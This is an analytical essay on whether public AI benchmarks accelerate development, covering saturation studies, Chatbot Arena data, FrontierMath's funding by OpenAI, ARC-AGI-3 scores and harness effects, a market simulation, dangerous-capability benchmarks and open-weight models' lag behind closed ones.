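Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether hiding a benchmark's questions makes it last longer. They measured how well each of 60 text benchmarks still separated the top five models on its leaderboard. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, *R*. They then defined a saturation index as exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the leading models are practically tied. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty was more than three times the gap, so the index was 0.92.

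By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public questions and those with hidden ones. They concluded that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the benchmarks had hidden questions, so the study might well have missed a considerable effect of secrecy, though the advice may still be sound.

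The index measures how close the best models' scores are to one another, regardless of how high they are. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace questions to prevent contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79%. If hidden questions slowed every developer equally, the top scores would still be close together, so the index would not show the delay.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 61 reports in which major developers presented new models. After adjusting for benchmark age, they found that benchmarks appearing in more of these reports were no more saturated than the others (correlation 0.05, p-value 0.73). If developers trained hard for the benchmarks they report most, one might expect those benchmarks to be more saturated. But the study included benchmarks from the reports only if they appeared in at least five, so it contains few that developers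 ignored.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was modest, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, and was not statistically significant by itself. The researchers suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target could explain the pattern, but they say their data don't establish the cause. Ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, since models get better every year and an old test doesn't get harder.

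An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives more direct evidence that developers can train for questions they haven't seen. Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak because visitors type new ones every day, but the new ones resemble the old ones. About 7% of the single-turn requests that Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month. A company that serves its own model to the Arena receives every request put to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data.

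To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of the training mixture that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from a small Llama model. They also ran the copies on MMLU to check general ability.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
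|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, without any attempt to find the best mixture of training data, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues inferred that the gains were specific to the Arena and didn't reflect wider ability. That inference goes a little too far, because a model could become much better at explaining a programming error to a user without knowing any more of the law or medicine that MMLU tests. A better check would have been to test the model on requests from people who had never used the Arena.

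LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of this size among human voters. ArenaHard's rankings generally have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but the correlation could be weaker for a model trained specially on Arena data. The experiment also shows what a developer could do, but it is conjecture that large developers were doing it. Singh and colleagues thought it likely because a high rank was so valuable. They also noted that, instead of training on the requests directly, a company could use them to decide how much mathematics or programming to include in its training data, in which case the Arena's visitors would be influencing the direction of development.

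### Pace, direction or scores?

The findings concern different effects of benchmarks. Some could fit under two headings, so the table lists each under the one that the evidence best supports.

| Finding | Best read as evidence about | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models lose their lead on MMLU and GSM8K after equal practice | Scores | Older models could catch up quickly |
| Developers take ideas for RL environments from public tests | Direction | Staff choose training tasks with the tests in mind, if Sutskever is right |
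| Meta tries 27 versions on Chatbot Arena | Direction | Votes on a public site may decide which version survives |
| Maverick comes second with a special version | Scores | The public got a different model |
| Arena data doubles the win rate on ArenaHard | Scores, perhaps ability | The check on wider ability was too narrow |
| Models look 0.12 units stronger on reported benchmarks | Scores | Little inflation, or too little data to detect it |
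| Claude does unusually well on SWE-bench Verified | Direction | Anthropic specialises in code, though customers could explain it |
| Hidden questions don't reduce saturation | Scores | The index measures how closely the best models are tied |

Nobody has shown that public benchmarks change the pace of development at a large developer. To show this, someone would have to compare a developer that had a benchmark with a similar one that didn't, or find an ability that arrived sooner than earlier trends predicted and rule out other causes, and nobody has done either.

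Large developers use public benchmarks before they write the launch announcement. Meta and Google tried unreleased models on the Arena, a public leaderboard, and OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified long enough for its flaws to embarrass the company. These companies might still have built much the same models without the public tests, as the redundancy argument claims. Meta's A/B tests could have replaced the Arena fairly well, but if Sutskever is right that teams take ideas for RL environments from public tests, it is harder to say where else those ideas would have come from.

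## What does publication supply that a private test cannot?

Rivals, customers and investors see a published benchmark score but not the result of an internal evaluation. The fourth premise of the redundancy argument, that publishing a benchmark only gives developers something to measure with, is therefore false if taken literally. But this visibility speeds up AI only if it leads somebody to build something sooner, and if nothing else would have had the same effect.

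### What rivals learn

A developer whose model scores 70% on an internal test can't tell whether that is good without knowing how rival models score. A public benchmark lets developers compare their models on the same test. They can also do this with a private test if their rivals sell access to their models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on tasks including programming, creative writing and questions about self-harm.

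A comparison like this tends to favour the company that runs it. If OpenAI has spent months trying to raise its model's score on an internal test, the model will have an advantage on that test that it may not have on others. A fair comparison needs a test that neither company has been working towards, or one that both have.

The rival can also withdraw access. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic did this in August 2025 after it discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code to test GPT-5. Anthropic considered the testing a breach of its terms, while OpenAI said it was standard in the industry. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so OpenAI could probably still compare the two companies' models.

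A developer cannot run private tests on a model that a rival has announced but not released, but it can read any benchmark scores the rival publishes. When OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December 2024, the public could not yet use it, but Google and Anthropic could read that it had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) puts models such as GPT-4 and Gemini at less than 2% on the same benchmark.

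### Scores that outsiders believe

OpenAI's marketing materials included a bar chart comparing o3's FrontierMath result with that of the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A similar chart for an internal test would have impressed fewer people, since a company can choose tasks that suit its model.

Truong and colleagues see the main weakness of private tests as the need to trust whoever runs them, since outsiders can't examine the tests and the organisation may have a stake in the result. Scale AI, for example, ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards but also sells training data to developers. Its hidden questions may resemble the data its clients bought, which would give those clients an advantage. The standards agency NIST also hides the images in its face recognition test, but people trust the results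 because NIST has no product to sell. These examples suggest that trust depends more on who owns the test than on whether the questions are secret. A developer's internal evaluation is the hardest to trust, because the company writes the test, runs it and profits from a good score.

A believable score brings rewards. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) list praise, downloads, citations and public trust, and argue that the prospect of these rewards leads researchers to design systems that can compete on benchmarks. Their paper is a philosophical critique of how benchmarks concentrate power and doesn't measure how much any developer changed its plans.

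Even if publishing a good score brings a company large rewards, those rewards may do little to speed up AI as a whole. A customer who switches from Google to OpenAI because of a benchmark score only moves revenue between the two companies. An engineer who chooses an employer by its leaderboard rank would probably have worked on AI anyway. To speed up the whole industry, scores have to attract money or people from outside it, or make the companies compete harder. They are most likely to do this through investors. The Decoder says benchmark results play a crucial role in attracting investment, but it gives no example of an investor persuaded by one.

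### Evidence that a method works

Truong and colleagues describe public benchmarks as "shared goals" that help many groups innovate together. When two groups try their methods on the same tasks, each can see whether the other's method is better and build on it. If they reported only scores on their own private tests, they would have to repeat each other's experiments to find out. Sharing results works best when the method is published with the score, but a score alone can at least persuade rivals that something works.

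The forum commenter who wrote about FrontierMath and ARC-AGI had this in mind, and suspected that the results had convinced other developers to let models reason for longer. Longer reasoning takes a lot of computing power, so a researcher who wanted to pursue it would have to convince a manager. The results could have helped, because a rise from 2% to 25% on a famously difficult test is a better argument than a colleague's enthusiasm. Everyone in the industry also knew the result and knew that the others did too, so each company had reason to expect its rivals to act and to worry about being late.

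But the dates don't fit this story very well. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, with a graph showing that accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November, and Google released one on 19 December, the day before OpenAI announced o3. So at least two rivals had chosen this direction before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o3's results. Those results may have persuaded slower companies, or led the early ones to spend more.

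OpenAI's September graph used the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. If public scores did persuade DeepSeek and Google, those scores may have come from a test that would exist even without AI benchmarks.

### Tests that other people write

Publication also lets developers use other people's work. OpenAI openly asked for such work in 2023, when it released the program OpenAI Evals alongside GPT-4. Truong and colleagues report that anyone could use the program to write a test and submit it to a public collection. OpenAI wanted people to report its models' shortcomings "to help guide improvements", and it offered access to GPT-4 in return for good tests.

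OpenAI evidently expected outsiders' tests to be useful in development, though that doesn't show how many of the tests changed a model. Their variety probably helped more than the labour they saved, because an accountant or a chess player will notice failures that nobody at OpenAI would think to look for. Developers would hear about some of these failures without public benchmarks, since users complain anyway. Companies also now write a growing share of published benchmarks themselves.

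A large developer can also pay for outside expertise. FrontierMath is the best-documented purchase of this kind.

### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept nearly all of them secret, and news coverage gave the impression that no AI company could see them. In fact OpenAI had commissioned the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owned them. The agreement gave the parties very different access:

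| | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 300 problems | Problems and solutions | Neither, unless OpenAI agreed in writing |
| A set of 50 problems held back for independent tests | Problems only | Neither |
| Scores from tests that Epoch AI ran | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 in December, and then added a one-sentence acknowledgement to its paper. In January 2025, after a contractor had complained in a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI explained who owned the problems and who could see them. It was still preparing the 50 held-back problems then, so OpenAI had tested o3 itself and nobody had checked the result. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, recalls that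 many people found the score literally unbelievable. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet.

The benchmark probably cost little. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate a cost of $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems. With 300 problems, the commenter's other assumptions give roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. OpenAI could easily have paid that, and large developers have discussed spending far more on RL environments.

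One can read the purchase as evidence against the redundancy argument. If OpenAI had already owned 300 unpublished problems of the same quality, it would have had little reason to buy these. OpenAI then commissioned an even harder set. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems and offered to sell anyone access to the programs that check the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* names OpenAI as the only buyer at launch, so OpenAI was still buying mathematics tests from outside more than a year and a half after o3.

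But OpenAI may have paid partly to have a respected outside organisation's name on the test. A record score on such a test is more persuasive in a launch announcement than a record on an internal one, especially if readers don't know who funded the test. If this was the motive, the payment shows how much OpenAI would spend on a believable score, but very little about what it lacked.

The purchase also supports the redundancy argument, because OpenAI got the problems under a contract rather than through publication. If Epoch AI had delivered the same 300 problems and never announced them, OpenAI would have had the same measuring tool. Google and Anthropic did learn from publication, but only what kind of problems FrontierMath contained and how models scored on them.

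Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have come up with the idea. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The mathematicians might not have worked directly with OpenAI, either. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) cites Carina Hong, a doctoral student, who said that most of the six main contributors she had heard from weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access. OpenAI could have hired other mathematicians, but it would first have had to think of the project and find someone to run it. In this case, Epoch AI's decision to make the benchmark may have mattered more to OpenAI's own work than the decision to publish it.

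It is unclear how much the FrontierMath problems helped OpenAI build better models. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train on them, and one of its researchers said that the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Several people on LessWrong thought that a promise not to train did not address the main concern. One argued that a company that can run the test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep the best ideas, whereas a score for each finished model only measures the company's progress.

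This argument fit FrontierMath poorly in 2024, although it is a good one about tests in general. If the best available models solved less than 2% of the 300 problems, they solved fewer than six. Small experimental models would have solved almost none, so their scores could hardly have shown which of two training methods was better. The test would have become much more useful for comparing training methods once models could solve a quarter of it.

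Many of the problems OpenAI paid for also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI has made only twelve problems public. If all of them had been public, outside mathematicians could have checked them at no cost to OpenAI and might have found many of these errors sooner, but every developer could also have trained on the problems.

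### Private copies of public tests

Developers can also copy the design of a public benchmark. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a small example. While preparing for AIMO-2, a mathematics competition for AI models, the team built a private test from 256 problems on a public website. The problems came from two student contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The team chose these contests because they matched AIMO-2 in topics and difficulty, and because most of the problems asked for a single number as the answer. It used only problems from 2024 and 2025, which models were less likely to have seen in training.

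Large developers disclose much less about where their tests come from. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites training techniques that let models "leverage public benchmarks" as one reason it is hard to keep test questions out of the training data. The report doesn't explain what "leverage" means. Google might train on questions of the same type, or on the practice questions that some benchmarks include. Google also describes filters that search the training data for test questions by wording and meaning. Such filters are meant to catch copies and paraphrases, so they would probably let through a new problem written in the same style.

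Lambert thinks OpenAI has private tests similar to public ones, and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale. Both also suggest copying, but none of this evidence shows what share of a large developer's internal evaluations began as copies.

That share matters a great deal to the redundancy argument. Suppose a company has 200 internal tests, 120 of which follow the design of a public benchmark. If public benchmarks had never existed, the company would have the other 80, plus however many of the 120 its staff would have thought of themselves, yet someone making the argument would cite all 200 as evidence that it doesn't need public benchmarks. If the staff would have thought of 100, public benchmarks made little difference. If they would have thought of ten, the company would have less than half of its present tests. A list of its current tests doesn't show which is true. One would need to know when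 the company built each test, which public benchmark it imitated, and whether anyone had proposed something similar before.

Developers can invent tests on their own. OpenAI did so in 2021, when it needed to test a model trained on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that GitHub already contained solutions to many existing programming problems, so OpenAI's researchers wrote 164 new problems by hand, with an average of nearly eight automatic checks per problem. OpenAI then published this internal test as HumanEval, and other developers used it for years. More recently, Anthropic used its own records to build a test of how models respond to stalled research, and that test has no obvious public precedent.

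These examples strongly suggest that large developers would have some good tests without public benchmarks. But they don't show that developers would have thought of the same tests as soon. OpenAI wrote HumanEval when it already had a programming model to measure. A public benchmark can appear before a company has decided to work on an ability, so the company doesn't have to design a test from nothing when it starts.

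The effect of publication also depends on whether we consider one benchmark or all of them. If a university group decides not to publish another set of competition mathematics problems, developers lose almost nothing, since they can imitate dozens of others or use the AIME. If nobody had published any benchmarks in the past ten years, developers might have far fewer internal tests, and worse ones. A single benchmark matters more when it is the first to measure an ability, because developers have nothing else to imitate. School contests provide templates for mathematics tests, but no school contest involves running a machine-learning experiment for a week.

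## Which abilities would get less attention without a public test?

How soon a developer would write its own test for an ability depends mostly on whether customers pay for that ability and whether a good test of it is hard to build. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI puzzles, uses similar criteria in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to predict which work AI will automate next. It expects companies to begin where they can gather enough data, computing power and labour, and where the investment pays. It adds that automatic graders are expensive to build, even for programming.

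| | A good test is easy to build | A good test is hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers pay** | Fixing software bugs | Drafting a contract that will survive a dispute years later |
| **Customers don't pay** | Winning ordinary video games | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game |

The argument that public benchmarks are redundant is strongest for bug fixing, because customers pay for it and a script can usually check the result. Some of these checks will be faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench, but a developer with so much revenue at stake has a strong reason to repair them.

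Hardly anyone pays for a model that can win video games, but the skill takes almost no work to test because every game already ends in a win or a loss. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model has beaten Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire. A benchmark made of commercial games would give a developer little except a ranking to publicize.

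A law firm would pay for AI that drafts reliable contracts, but a mistake in a contract may not show until the parties have a dispute. Lawyers can grade the drafts, but they are slow and often disagree. A large developer would still try to build a test and might need a year to get it right. If a university group found a cheap and reliable way to grade contracts, the developer would almost certainly adopt it.

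For the puzzle game, the redundancy argument's first and third premises look false, because the developer has no test and no obvious reason to want one. So if the argument is right about bug fixing, public benchmarks should matter most for contracts and puzzle games, where good tests are hard to build.

The simple model of time saved applies to both cases, again with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of having no good contract test, would need 12 months to build one, and progresses three-quarters as fast without it. If the developer has an 80% chance of adopting a public test, publishing one saves 1.2 months on average. Suppose the same developer has a 95% chance of having no test of unfamiliar puzzle games, wouldn't build one for 36 months, and progresses a tenth as fast without it. Even with only a 10% chance of adoption, publishing a puzzle-game test saves about 3.1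 months on average. If that chance falls below about 4%, publishing the contract test saves more time.

A public benchmark can draw much more attention to an ability that nobody pays for, but only if developers decide to care about the benchmark. The ARC-AGI puzzles suggest that developers may ignore such a benchmark for years and then care about it a great deal.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

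François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules. Although the benchmark was public and well known to researchers, OpenAI's GPT models hardly improved on it for four years. Their best score rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

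Scores then rose quickly, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits to a 2024 contest that offered $600,000 for passing 85% and drew more than 1,430 teams. Nobody won that prize, but the best entries passed 50%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, though its staff said these were a tiny fraction of the training data and the company had done no work specifically for the benchmark.

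The prize money may well have redirected the contestants' effort, but it doesn't explain o3 well, since OpenAI had been developing reasoning models for its own purposes. *ARC-AGI-3* names reasoning before answering as the innovation that let language models solve the puzzles at all, and publishing the puzzles had not been enough on its own to produce that innovation.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out how to win by experimenting, and then do it. People can solve all the games, most of them in a few minutes.

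The foundation set up a studio to make the games, wrote its own game engine, and kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished every level at the first attempt. Money was probably not the main obstacle. The foundation tested about 500 people and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, so one session each would have cost about $57,500 before small bonuses. The studio often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. A large developer could easily afford all this, but it probably wouldn't have done the work without customers asking for it.

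The scoring rule rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical good human player takes *h* actions to finish a level and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the test stops any attempt that goes past that point. Later levels count more than early ones.

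When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on a hidden set of games, 0.50% (the foundation revised the release scores in April). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. This harness is the same for every company's models.

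Most of the rise probably came from models that understood more of the games, because ARC Prize observed that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Small gains in efficiency can also produce large gains in score because of the squared term. A model that finished every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions would score about 31%, while one that used 1.3 times the human number would score about 59%.

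### Targeting or general improvement?

Developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could train on the older puzzles by repeatedly writing new ones, solving them, checking the solutions automatically and learning from its successful reasoning, until it has practised on millions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour codes (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while solving a puzzle, although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

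This is good evidence that Gemini saw ARC puzzles in training, but much weaker evidence that Google set out to raise the score, because anyone who collects text and code from the internet will pick up public puzzles.

Chollet evidently suspected developers of deliberately targeting benchmarks. Commenters in a Hacker News thread started by intenex quote him as writing in February 2026 that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would "go up fast" if large companies targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. They also quote him as recalling, after Astra's result, that he had expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took about half that time. In the quoted remark, Chollet treats the speed as a sign that AI is progressing faster than he expected, though it could also be a sign of targeting.

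ARC-AGI-3 is harder to target than the older puzzles were. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are more difficult and deliberately different. Preparation for a few games also doesn't always carry over to others. Researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses around three public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. A company that trained a model on thousands of varied home-made games might do much better on the hidden ones. The foundation says its official leaderboard discounts such preparation "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect a company's training data.

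The other explanation is that models became better at reasoning and long tasks in general, which also made them better at the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Astra kept notes on each game in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented. One would expect this from a model that is good at mathematics and programming, although practice on similar games could teach the same habit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on several kinds of training and also claims record results in software engineering, science and office work, which practice on puzzle games alone wouldn't produce.

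Memory was also part of the difficulty. In July OpenAI's researchers were "puzzled" that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, so they read records of its games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When they let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's results show the same effect. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, on the same day as its 62.7%, so the difference comes from the harness rather than progress over time.

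OpenAI's July work is the clearest sign that this benchmark affected what a large developer's staff did. No customer had complained about puzzle games, but a low score on a famous test was enough to make researchers investigate, and OpenAI thanks ARC Prize for the analysis that inspired them. By its own account, OpenAI changed settings and not the model, then advised customers on which settings to use. The benchmark therefore redirected a small amount of effort, but this work doesn't show that a new ability arrived sooner.

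General improvement probably explains much of the rise. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.5% or less in the spring and far higher within months, while also getting better at work that customers do pay for. OpenAI probably also targeted ARC-AGI-3 to some extent, since it put the result in Astra's launch announcement and could easily make practice games. ARC Prize doesn't say in its analysis of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on such games, and without that information nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. Running the same models on equally strange games that no developer had heard of would be a useful check. If Astra did almost as well on those, narrow practice would be a poor explanation.

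The puzzle games may also be relevant to commercial work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that they require the same planning, adaptation, and handling of novelty and ambiguity as real work. An agent that can learn an unfamiliar game by experiment might also learn an unfamiliar accounting program, and businesses would pay for that. In that case the ability behind the games, like contract drafting, is in demand but hard to test. Developers would have worked on it anyway, and ARC-AGI-3 would mainly have given them a better way to measure it. If the foundation is wrong about the similarity, training on such games has diverted effort towards something of little use, and people should worry less about it getting less attention without a public test.

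### A simulation of developers, customers and benchmarks

To study what they can't test in reality, such as 2026 without ARC-AGI-3, researchers can run an artificial market as often as they like. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. In others, those decisions follow fixed rules.

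Each simulated AI model has six abilities: reasoning, programming, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark rewards a particular mixture of these, which the developers can't see and must infer from their scores. Every month a developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. To decide which abilities its research should improve, it combines what it believes the benchmarks reward with a noisy signal of what its customers need:

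research target = 0.8 × benchmark signal + 0.2 × customer signal

On average, reasoning makes up about 26% of what the benchmarks reward but 18% of what customers need at the start, while communication makes up 17% of what the benchmarks reward and 27% of what customers need. With the formula's weights of 0.8 for benchmarks and 0.2 for customers, a developer that had learned these averages would direct about 24% of its research at reasoning and 19% at communication. If the weights were swapped, it would direct about 20% at reasoning and 25% at communication.

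In this simulation, public benchmarks lead developers to give communication less attention and reasoning more. But this follows directly from the 0.8 weight, which Dave and colleagues chose and kept the same for every developer in every run they report. It isn't an estimate of how OpenAI or Anthropic makes decisions. A company with Anthropic's revenue from programming might well give customers more than a fifth of the weight.

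In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues compared runs in which all 13 benchmarks had public questions with runs in which all 13 had hidden questions. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between its score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best. They assumed that hidden questions reward a somewhat different mixture of abilities from public ones. With language models in charge, hiding the questions narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

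The clinical benchmark shows why hiding questions can backfire. It mostly tests medical knowledge, but the simulated developers are better at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole have rewarded reasoning more. The hidden questions happen to give more credit for reasoning, so scores go up even though the models are no more useful to a hospital than before.

Hiding the questions changed scores far more than abilities. In the runs with fixed rules, between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap came from the different marking, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks the effect on what the models could do was indistinguishable from zero. But those rules don't let a developer change its priorities among benchmarks, which is one of the main ways secrecy could matter, so the results don't establish that secrecy does little to slow developers down. Dave and colleagues didn't make the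 same calculation for the runs with language models, where developers can change their priorities.

They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of any real market. They had to choose by hand which abilities each benchmark rewards, and nobody has checked their formula for satisfaction against real users. The results also depend on which benchmarks they include. When they started the runs with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the gap for clinical and legal reasoning never widened under the fixed rules. They also can't compare the results with a real market, because outsiders can't observe models' true abilities or how developers divide their research budgets.

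The simulated developers have no internal evaluations, which is the most important omission for the dispute about acceleration. The first premise of the redundancy argument is therefore false in every run, and no run shows what happens without public benchmarks. Both would be fairly easy to change, because the code is public. One could give a developer a private test of some ability, remove the public one, and measure how much later the ability arrives with different values in place of 0.8. The result would still depend on assumptions, but those assumptions would be about the question in dispute.

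### Dangerous abilities that few people would buy

Every ability in the simulation has some customers, but in reality almost no legitimate customer wants a model that can plan a biological attack. Many people concerned about AI want benchmarks for such abilities.

The head of a project that tracks scores on existing benchmarks defended this work on a forum. The project head argued that AI companies mostly do what makes money and show no sign of wanting to seize power with biological weapons, so they have no reason to chase a high score on a test of bioweapons ability. Companies do chase high scores on tests of valuable abilities, such as METR's, but they would do so even if nobody tracked the scores. The project also creates no benchmarks of its own. These last two points defend tracking scores but not creating a new benchmark. The project head thought new tests of economically or scientifically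 useful abilities were far more likely to speed up dangerous AI, and admitted that even the value of tracking was "not obvious".

Another participant asked what would stop careless developers from optimising for the tracked tests, which the participant thought was 73% likely to happen. The reply repeated the argument about money. That argument is reasonable for careless companies, which still need revenue, but not for a hostile developer, which might want a weapon more than revenue.

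Even for an ordinary company, the argument depends on the claim that the ability has no market. A drug company would pay for a model that can explain why a virus culture keeps failing, and the same skill could help someone grow a virus for an attack. Cybersecurity is a clearer case, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, alongside its results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3. Developers will evidently advertise a dangerous ability if enough legitimate customers have a use for it.

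Some abilities have no respectable use, such as planning how to spread a disease as widely as possible. A top score on a public benchmark for such an ability would bring a company bad publicity and the attention of regulators, so the benchmark is unlikely to make the company want the ability more. Its models may still improve at the task as they learn more biology, but this would happen without the benchmark too.

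A hostile developer already wants the ability, so a public test matters only if the developer lacks one of its own. A government weapons programme has scientists who can write one, so a public test would be almost as redundant for it as for OpenAI. A small group might have nobody who could write a test, and it couldn't afford to train a leading model from scratch, but it might adapt a model that someone else had released and use the public test to check whether its changes were working.

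Keeping a benchmark private hinders a small group working in secret more than it hinders a large company. If the benchmark's makers withhold the questions and refuse to score answers for strangers, the group can't use it to compare versions of its model. A large company can pay specialists to write similar questions, but the group would struggle to hire any. If a detailed description of the test is public, though, the group could still learn which steps of an attack specialists consider the most difficult.

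## Do open-weight developers rely more on public benchmarks?

Open-weight developers release their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models themselves. The best known are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, although OpenAI and Google also release some open-weight models.

Companies that mainly publish open weights have good reasons to rely on public benchmarks. Some have much less money for their own tests. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), while Anthropic's was $4.59 billion. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.) Open-weight developers also learn less from users, because people who run a downloaded model on their own machines send the developer no requests, ratings or monthly payments. The House Homeland Security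 Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. The developers probably can't see most of it either.

If these companies fit their models to public tests more than closed developers do, their models should score closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on those with hidden questions.

### The gap on public and hidden questions

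A study posted on a forum in 2026 made this comparison with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight with hidden questions. It divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured how long an open-weight model took to cross it after the first closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, had done so.

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later. The study counts this pair once for each benchmark on which R1 caught up this way, and dates the gap to R1's release. It therefore estimates how old a closed model's lead was when an open-weight model caught up, and does not cover leads that are still open.

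The study concludes from about 110 such data points that the best open-weight models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with hidden items. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

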